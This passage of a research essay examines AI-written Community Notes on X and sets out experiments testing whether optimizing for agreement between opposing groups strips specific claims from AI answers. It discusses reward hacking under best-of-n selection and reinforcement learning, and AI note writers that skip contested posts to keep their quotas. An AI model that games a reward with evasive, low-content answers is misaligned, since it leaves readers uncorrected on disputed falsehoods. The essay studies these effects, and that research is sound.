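Several rules make it hard for a vague note to succeed. Before an AI writer can publish, at least 95% of its 50 most recent test notes must contain working links. If a note describes a video as old or out of context, the Community Writer's screenshot filter requires a source that shows the same video in its original setting.

The Community Writer can also revise a note that hasn't yet succeeded. Another filter then compares the two versions and checks the revision for new claims, better sources or a stronger argument. It also accepts cuts that make the note more concise, focused or correct, so a revision can add or remove detail.

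These rules encourage specific claims but don't guarantee true ones. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a mistaken note on a video of a No Kings protest led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. Screenshots of the note spread before raters had finished judging it. The note was wrong rather than vague, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Ratings from left, neutral and right

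For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and then wrote it. The researchers did not train either model on ratings. They told GPT-5-mini to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and filtered the notes with ClaimOpinion.

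The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. On average, a larger share of each group of raters found the AI notes helpful.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

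The advantage was smaller among raters with more extreme views. Li and Bakker scored each rating as 0, 0.5 or 1 and fitted a curve to the difference between AI and human notes:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Here f is the rater's position on the viewpoint scale, with negative numbers on the left. The AI notes' advantage is 0.104 at the center and 0.100 at −0.5, but only 0.013 at +0.5. It reaches zero at about −1.0 and +0.55, and beyond those points on the curve, human notes do better. A curve this simple may fit poorly at the ends, but it suggests that a reward based on average approval would favor the AI's notes much more clearly than one based on the least satisfied raters.

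The AI also succeeded on controversial subjects. Its advantage at the center was 0.113 for posts about politics and elections, slightly above the overall figure. It was largest for health and medicine, at 0.170, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content.

Raters can also attach tags to explain their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and unbiased language (48% against 46%), and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%).

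Raters chose tags about content at almost the same rates for AI and human notes. Among people with reservations about a note, 38% said the AI notes missed key points and 39% said the same of the human notes. Among those who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 66% said the AI notes gave important context and 65% said so of the human notes. These figures are evidence against the AI notes having won approval by leaving things out. But the AI notes were a third longer, averaging 36 words against 27, so they may have contained less information per word, though nobody counted the claims to check.

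*GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and Kan, 2026) measures content more directly. In an offline test of another AI note writer, a language model scores each note from 1 to 5 for how fully it covers the key facts and context in a helpful note written by a person. This completeness score would detect that an AI note left out a crucial date only if the human note included it. If cross-group approval tends to remove certain facts, the human note may lack them too.

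Among notes with at least 30 ratings, AI notes were about as likely as human notes to earn helpful status (27.9% versus 27.0%, a difference that could easily be chance), but much less likely to be labeled not helpful (0.6% versus 4.6%). This could be because the AI notes say little that anyone would object to, but good sources and a calm tone would also produce this pattern.

The most common complaint specific to the AI was that its notes were unnecessary. Among people with reservations, 37% said this of AI notes and 26% of human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them when it should not have written a note.

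### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

An earlier experiment, *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), used much stronger selection on wording. It began with posts that had several proposed notes, none of which had won enough support. GPT-4o-mini combined different sets of these notes into 100 drafts per post. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings predicted how a random sample of raters would judge each draft, and the Community Notes formula turned the predictions into a bridging score. The program discarded drafts that were too long, expressed opinions or added new links, then chose the remaining draft with the highest score.

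The team recruited 42 Americans, split equally between left and right, and had them compare the winning drafts, called Supernotes, with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. They also rated it higher for covering the post's key claims and providing important context.

In one example, a post discussed President Biden's promise to cancel medical debt. An existing note said he had no authority to do so and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another note said his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote included both facts and dropped the first note's prediction that Biden would not be able to keep his promise. Like a balanced answer, it added a claim that could help each side accept it.

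Combining several notes adds content before any selection, though. In a follow-up that isolated the effect of selection, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts from the same set of 100 and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time. They were asked only which note was more helpful, so we don't know whether selection added or removed information.

The model may also have overestimated the scores of the notes it selected. De and colleagues used only posts whose Supernote had a predicted bridging score above 0.40, the threshold for showing a note, but the scores calculated from participants' ratings averaged 0.32. Choosing the highest of 100 predictions tends to favor those that are too high by chance. However, each note had only about five ratings, and the formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, which could explain much of the gap.

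### What people asked the AI to change

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) analyzes all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, covering 10,600 posts, and uses GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by type.

The most common type, which made up 40%, challenged a claim in the note. Another 21% were about Community Notes policy or whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context, such as an explanation of the difference between net worth and cash. Only 4% asked for changes to the wording or layout, although in one of the printed examples someone asks Grok to neutralize a note because it is "too direct". The categories don't record whether people wanted a note to be more or less specific.

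Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (38%) and changes to wording or layout (31%). It adopted only 1% of suggestions that mainly expressed a personal or moral opinion. This makes it harder for one side to push its views into a note, but the figures are little evidence of how Grok treats facts that one side dislikes.

De and colleagues then examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. The bridging score rose by 0.085 more when the revision responded to a challenge to the note's claims, and by 0.081 more when it changed the wording or layout. Adding context also seemed to help, but that result was not statistically significant. With so few revisions, a real benefit from added context could easily go undetected.

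Improvements were 0.034 points smaller after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints. That could be a problem for content if partisans are the ones who notice omissions, but their suggestions may also have been less accurate or more one-sided.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes earned the helpful status needed to reach the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. But half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, and a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, so their low success rate is poor evidence of what people thought of the content.

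### Silence

If a false post gets no note, its readers learn nothing from Community Notes, just as a user learns nothing when a chatbot refuses to answer.

X's quotas give AI writers a reason to be cautious. A writer's hit rate is its number of helpful notes minus its number of not helpful ones, divided by the number it submitted, leaving out some notes that few people have rated. A writer can submit up to 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, 200 at 15%, and 500 at 20%. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore raises the possible net number of helpful notes from 5 a day to 100.

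Suppose a writer submits 400 notes a day with a hit rate of 20%, then adds 100 notes on contested posts, where its hit rate is 5%. Its overall rate falls to 17%, and under X's formula its daily limit drops from 500 to 320. A developer who wants to publish many notes therefore has good reason to avoid those posts, even though some of the extra notes would succeed.

The quotas also spare volunteers from rating thousands of bad notes, and many posts are rightly left without a note. Most posts in the largest feed got there because of a single sign of doubt, and many are probably accurate, harmless or seen by too few people to attract ten ratings.

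The step that predicts whether a note will succeed discards some posts by mistake. Miller and colleagues checked how many posts with a successful human note their system would have considered. The largest feed contained 73.4% of them, but the prediction step cut this to 55.8%, discarding about a quarter of those in the feed. Some of these posts could get another chance in the smaller feeds, where the step is more lenient or switched off.

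Li and Bakker told their AI to write nothing when it was unsure. It judged that 29.0% of posts did not need a note and that another 6.9% lacked enough evidence. People later wrote successful notes on 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second. These missed opportunities make up about 3% of all the posts the AI considered.

Both checks probably underestimate the problem on contested subjects, because they count skipping a post as a mistake only if someone else's note on it won approval across viewpoints. If one side rejects every accurate correction of a false post, no note succeeds, and skipping the post counts as correct. The Community Writer's prediction step learns from the same outcomes, so it can't distinguish a post that needs no correction from one whose correction divides raters.

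### How the publication rule leaves posts without notes

X's publication rule leaves many notes unpublished, whether people or AI write them. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) counted 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them, or about 11%. Many of the rest had good ratings but too few of them.

The formula that calculates the bridging score causes this by pulling it toward zero. If k is the number of ratings, and r is the average rating after subtracting what raters' leniency and viewpoints explain, the score is approximately

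r × k / (k + 9)

A note with 50 ratings needs an r of about 0.47 to reach the threshold of 0.40, and a note with only 10 ratings needs 0.76. Laprevotte recalculated the scores of 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main scoring model's other conditions, and found that 34% would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. But 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

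Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, including support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale. On past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had chosen at random found 85.8% of these additions helpful, about the same as the 86.5% for notes that only X's system published. Developers could therefore publish more notes while still requiring support from both sides. However, X's published notes as a whole scored higher, at 90.8%, and the rule would make it easier for a coordinated group to get a note published.

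### False claims about elections

Contested posts still often go without a note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined posts on X that made false claims about the US midterm elections and found that only 13 had a Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). One claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of those posts had a note.

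NewsGuard put the failure rate at 93.1%. The Straits Times quotes this as a share of false claims, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it as a share of sampled posts. If it is a share of posts, 13 successes imply a sample of about 190.

Election posts had the same problem before X let AI write notes. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found that X was not showing accurate notes on 209 (74%) of 283 misleading posts about US elections (Fortune, 2024). The later figure of 93% doesn't show that coverage got worse, because the two groups chose their posts differently.

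Human volunteers may also prefer easier subjects. In a sample of election posts from 2024, Poynter (2024) found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and relatively uncontroversial. Posts falsely claiming that technology companies were biased came next, ahead of posts on more sensitive subjects such as problems at polling places.

NewsGuard's figure doesn't show why a post had no note. Perhaps nobody proposed one, too few people rated it, or the two sides disagreed about it. AI writers may also have seen the post and skipped it. Only this last reason would be a direct effect of AI selection, although AI notes could affect the others by competing for volunteers' time.

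Overall, AI has probably reduced the number of misleading posts left without a helpful note. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI. But Miller and colleagues don't report how many of these posts involved facts that left and right dispute. AI writers could greatly increase the number of notes on fake videos and celebrity rumors without increasing the number on disputed election claims. To find out, researchers would need a sample of false posts selected regardless of whether they received a helpful note, and a record of which ones the AI writers saw and skipped.

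## The experiments that would test the claim

No published study appears to have varied how strongly a system optimizes for agreement between opposing groups and then measured how much its answers say. Blair and Larson (2025) came closest in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They had Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, draft statements for groups in the Habermas Machine data, and kept the best of 1 to 50 drafts. They scored each draft by how unlikely a language model would be to write it when told to argue a given member's opinion, and used the score for the member it suited least, so lower scores are better. The average score fell from 18.6 for a single draft to 6.9 for the best of 20, and was no better for the best of 50.

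Blair and Larson also had GPT-4.1 rank statements from each member's point of view, but neither measure shows how much a statement says. They warn that a program choosing one word at a time may pick uninformative words that "avoid commitment" when no other word suits everyone, but they did not test for this. Their published examples are mixed. For one US county, they combined the opinions of 41 people. The worst-scoring statement contained the most concrete proposals, such as traffic cameras, while the best-scoring one mostly listed problems. But when five people disagreed about whether this is a golden age of democracy, the method with the best average score produced a flat "no", although two of them had said yes. Any language model also assigns a higher probability to generic text, so this score might favor it even if people didn't.

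*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares ways of choosing a consensus statement. One is to ask GPT to pick, from 100 statements, one that "engages substantively with the topic". The paper evaluates the methods by agreement and does not measure the statements' content.

Four experiments, listed here from cheapest to most expensive, would fill the gap.

### Rescoring answers that people have already rated

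Stray and colleagues have published their survey data as the PARETO dataset. It includes all 1,600 answers, the ratings and each rater's position on the issue, so the first experiment needs only new measurements of the text. A language model without access to the ratings would count each answer's hedges and extract its relevant, checkable claims. It would then sort the claims into those that help one side, those that help the other, and those that both sides accept.

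Researchers could then fit this formula to the individual ratings:

approval = q + t + a × shared claims + g × own-side claims − c × other-side claims + h × hedges + w × words + error

The term q is an average for each question, so the formula compares only answers to the same question. The term t is an average for each combination of answer type and rater's side, which keeps an answer's overall slant from looking like an effect of its claims. The most important results are g and c, the gain and loss from a contested claim in the toy model.

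PARETO has only about 19 ratings per answer, or nine or ten per side, so noise would distort a simpler test that correlates the lower side's average approval of each answer with its number of claims. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average has a standard error of about 0.10. Suppose one answer's true approval is 0.65 on both sides, and another's is 0.75 on one side and 0.60 on the other. The true minimums are 0.65 and 0.60, but the minimums calculated from these ratings would average 0.594 and 0.590. Noise lowers the calculated minimum most when the two sides' true approval is close, so it almost hides the first answer's advantage.

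*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) makes the same point in its study of AI models' accuracy on their worst-served group. When group scores are noisy, errors come both from picking the wrong group as the lowest and from having more groups to pick from. Researchers should therefore estimate each side's approval from the whole dataset before taking the lower one.

The dataset's 200 questions, with eight answers each, are enough to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.075 within questions. If true approval varies by 0.08 between answers to the same question, roughly the spread across PARETO's eight types of answer, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.12, which is still above that level.

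Nobody assigned the claims at random, though. A model that gives more figures may also write more clearly or sound more confident, and the formula can't fully separate these effects.

### Pairs that differ only in vagueness or hedging

To find out what causes approval, researchers need to change one feature at a time. They could start with a balanced answer to each of PARETO's 200 questions and write four versions of it. Here is how one sentence might change:

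| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 minimum wage would leave 1.3 million workers jobless. | The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 minimum wage might perhaps leave 1.3 million workers jobless. |
| Vague | Budget experts have estimated that a higher minimum wage would affect employment. | Budget experts have estimated that a higher minimum wage might perhaps affect employment. |

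Comparing the rows measures the effect of vagueness, and comparing the columns measures the effect of hedging. The double-rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used would make the side effects of rewriting similar across all the versions.

A language model asked to make an answer vague may simply add hedges, so the instructions need care. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how AI models report political parties' positions, obscures a party's position in five ways without explicit hedges. One replaces a statement of support with a declaration that the subject is a high priority. Another makes support depend on a condition nobody can measure, such as placing no "disproportionate burden" on the middle class. Researchers could adapt these methods to arguments and add a similar one for facts, such as replacing a figure with "a significant number".

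Half of the participants should choose between two versions shown side by side, and the other half should rate a single version. People who see only the vague version may not notice that a figure is missing, as they will when they see both. Most reward models learn from side-by-side choices, but chatbot users normally see one answer. If vague answers lose side by side but rate as well as specific ones when seen alone, collecting comparisons instead of single ratings would itself protect against vagueness.

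Detecting a 55–45 preference with 80% power takes about 780 independent choices from each side. Five people per side for each of the 200 questions would give 1,000 choices per side, which leaves some room for similarity between choices on the same question. Testing both vagueness and hedging would take 4,000 choices across the two sides. If each person judges four pairs, that requires 1,000 people, far fewer than the 7,434 in PARETO.

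A fifth version should replace each contested claim with an uncontested one of the same length. The toy model predicts that optimization will favor this kind of omission.

### Choosing the best of up to 1,000 drafts

The third experiment applies optimization and measures what happens to the text.

1. Collect 400 contested questions and 400 uncontested ones on the same topics, such as how Congress sets the minimum wage. PARETO's questions are about values, so the contested set should also include disputes over facts.
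2. Have an open model write 1,000 drafts of 110 to 130 words for each question.
3. Train separate reward models to predict each side's approval, using ratings of answers to other questions.
4. Score every draft with the five rewards in the table below.
5. Find the winning drafts for n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 250 and 1,000.
6. Count hedges and relevant claims, check the claims' accuracy, and record how many questions get no answer.
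7. Have people from both sides rate a sample of the winners.

| Reward | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the two sides' predicted approval |
| Minimum | Lower of the two sides' predicted approval |
| Bridging | Community Notes intercept, with no answer if every draft is below 0.40 |
| One side only (control) | Lower of two predictions of the same side's approval |
| General quality (control) | Score from an ordinary reward model |

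The one-sided control uses two reward models, each trained on half of that side's ratings. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that combining several reward models cautiously can itself reduce overoptimization, so the minimum of two sides might behave differently from the mean for that reason alone. Because the control also takes a minimum over two models, any remaining difference comes from having opposing groups.

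The bridging reward has a threshold because, with equal numbers of raters on each side, the intercept ranks drafts almost exactly as the mean rating does. As the number of drafts, n, grows, so does the chance that at least one passes the threshold. Choosing from more drafts could therefore leave fewer questions unanswered while removing claims from the answers, so researchers would need to measure both effects.

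Keeping length fixed prevents a reward model's bias toward long or short answers from changing the claim count. It also prevents answers from saying less by being shorter, so a smaller run should let length vary.

The experiment needs 800,000 drafts, which is practical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) scored about 10 million answers, 12,600 for each of 800 prompts, though it used small models. Researchers can reuse each question's 1,000 drafts for every n. For example, the top draft would win 1.6% of random sets of 16, and a similar calculation gives every other draft's chance. Weighting each draft's claim count by its chance of winning gives a much more precise average than picking 16 drafts once. This doesn't help at n = 1,000, where each question has only one winner.

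Researchers could collect human ratings of the winning answers to 128 contested questions at n = 1, 16 and 1,000. The draft at n = 1 is the same for all five rewards, so each question has up to 11 answers. If ten raters from each side rate each answer, that makes about 28,000 ratings, close to the 29,736 answer readings in PARETO. This would be enough to detect a change of about 0.04 in one side's average approval, if individual ratings vary as much as assumed above.

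These ratings would distinguish the effect of optimizing for approval from errors in the reward model. The highest of 1,000 predictions is usually too high by chance, so researchers should check whether the gap between predicted and actual approval is larger for answers with fewer relevant claims.

### How many answers each comparison needs

Suppose researchers compare the claim counts of selected and unselected answers, and the true difference is d standard deviations. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

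2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d² answers

The values of d below come from the earlier calculation of how best-of-n sampling amplifies a correlation of 0.2 between the score and a feature of the text.

| Drafts (n) | Expected shift (standard deviations) | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | about 540 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 128 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 37 |

The effect of weak selection takes the most answers to detect. The Community Writer chooses among three drafts, and an experiment with 100 answers per group would probably miss the effect of that choice. The correlation of 0.2 is only a guess. If the true correlation is 0.1, every shift is half as large and every comparison requires four times as many answers.

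Comparing contested with uncontested questions takes more answers, because researchers have to estimate a shift for each kind and subtract one from the other. Detecting a difference of 0.35 between the two shifts takes 256 answers in each group. Errors in counting claims raise that number. If a program's counts have a correlation of 0.87 with the true counts, it rises by about a third, to roughly 340, which the 400 questions of each kind would cover.

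### The same rewards under reinforcement learning

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL distance of at most 5.9 nats from the original model, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. The fourth experiment would use reinforcement learning to train separate models on the mean, the minimum, each of the two controls, and the minimum multiplied by a score for accurate, relevant claims. Multiplying by this score copies the safeguard Phan and colleagues used against evasive answers, and comparing the minimum with and without it would show how much difference it makes.

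Researchers should save a copy of the model at 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 nats, then have each copy answer the same 800 questions, none of them used in training. The square roots of these distances are evenly spaced, so if the number of claims follows the earlier formula, it should drop by about the same amount from each copy to the next. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had started giving a new kind of answer that the reward scores too highly.

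To compare these results with best-of-n sampling, researchers should match the two methods by proxy score instead of KL distance.

Training runs also differ by chance, so 800 answers from one run are good evidence about that model but weak evidence about the reward. Each reward needs at least three runs. It also needs more than one starting model, because *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* found that the improvements for the worst-served group that survived its checks did not carry over from one language model to another. Testing five rewards on two starting models, with three runs of each combination, takes 30 runs. Phan and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

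To help identify the cause, researchers would do another set of runs in which they collect new ratings from both sides at each saved copy and retrain the reward models before continuing. If low-content answers come from reward-model error, retraining should bring the lost claims back. If people really prefer such answers, the model should keep dropping claims.

### Practical obstacles

Simulated raters would be much cheaper than people, and Stray and colleagues suggest building some and checking them against PARETO. But AI agents may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. On a version of the puzzle with a different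 answer, agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

Discussing a puzzle is different from rating an answer alone, but a similar bias in simulated raters would make contested claims seem to lower ratings less than they do. Researchers could use simulated raters to try out the software, but should check that they reproduce people's choices between the specific and vague versions before relying on them for results.

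Errors in counting claims matter more if they depend on the wording. Suppose a program tends to overlook a claim that follows "some argue". If optimization added hedges, the program would count fewer claims even though none had been lost. The rewritten pairs can test for this, because the plain and hedged versions contain the same claims and should get the same count. People should also check a sample of answers from both weak and strong optimization without knowing which is which.

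Counting only one hedge can miss most of a change in hedging. In the image-description study by Liang and colleagues, training roughly quadrupled the use of "seems to" but increased "possibly" by only about a fifth. For answers that recommend policies, researchers should also use the specificity scale from Ravi and colleagues, who expect statements like "the wage should be fair" to win support despite their low quality.

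Community Notes would be an obvious source of ratings. Li and colleagues call its public data a "unique testbed" for new training methods. But according to Miller and colleagues, X prohibits using its content or its programming interfaces to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model". It isn't clear whether a small reward model would count as one, and training a chatbot on that reward would be even harder to defend. Without X's permission, researchers could apply the published scoring formula to ratings they collect themselves.

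### What each result would mean

Before they start, researchers should decide which results would count for and against the claim. In this table, "controls" means the one-sided and general quality rewards.

| Result as optimization gets stronger | Effect on the claim | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| On contested questions, relevant claims fall more than under the controls, and both sides' actual approval rises | Confirms it | Approval effect |
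| Relevant claims fall in the same way, but actual approval falls and the reward models overrate low-content answers | Confirms it | Reward-model error |
| Relevant claims fall just as much under the controls | Limits it | Optimizing any learned reward has this effect |
| Relevant claims fall just as much on uncontested questions | Limits it | The reward disfavors detail, not just contested detail |
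| Relevant claims fall under the minimum but not the mean | Limits it | The effect depends on the aggregation rule |
| Relevant claims fall only under reinforcement learning at high KL distances | Limits it | Mild selection is safe |
| Hedges increase but relevant claims do not fall | Limits it | Answers sound more cautious but say as much |
| Relevant claims hold steady or rise, and stay accurate | Refutes it | Agreement and information are compatible |
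| Relevant claims rise but become less accurate | Refutes it | The danger is persuasive falsehood, not blandness |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, the number of claims on contested questions might fall under every reward, but fall most when the reward is the minimum. Optimizing for agreement would then worsen a decline that the other rewards also cause.

If the number of claims falls but actual approval stays the same, people are roughly indifferent between the fuller and emptier answers. Even a perfect reward model would then score the two about equally, so developers who wanted fuller answers would have to reward information directly.

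Finding no significant loss would refute the claim only if the estimate were precise. With 400 contested questions, the margin of error at n = 1,000 would be about 0.14 standard deviations. If the number of claims per answer has a standard deviation of two, an estimate of no change would rule out an average loss of more than about 0.3 claims.

That average could still hide losses on particular issues. Optimization might remove contested claims from answers about abortion, where many conservatives disapproved of balanced answers, while adding them to answers about the minimum wage. With 20 questions per issue, the margin of error for each issue would be about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect only large losses on any one issue.
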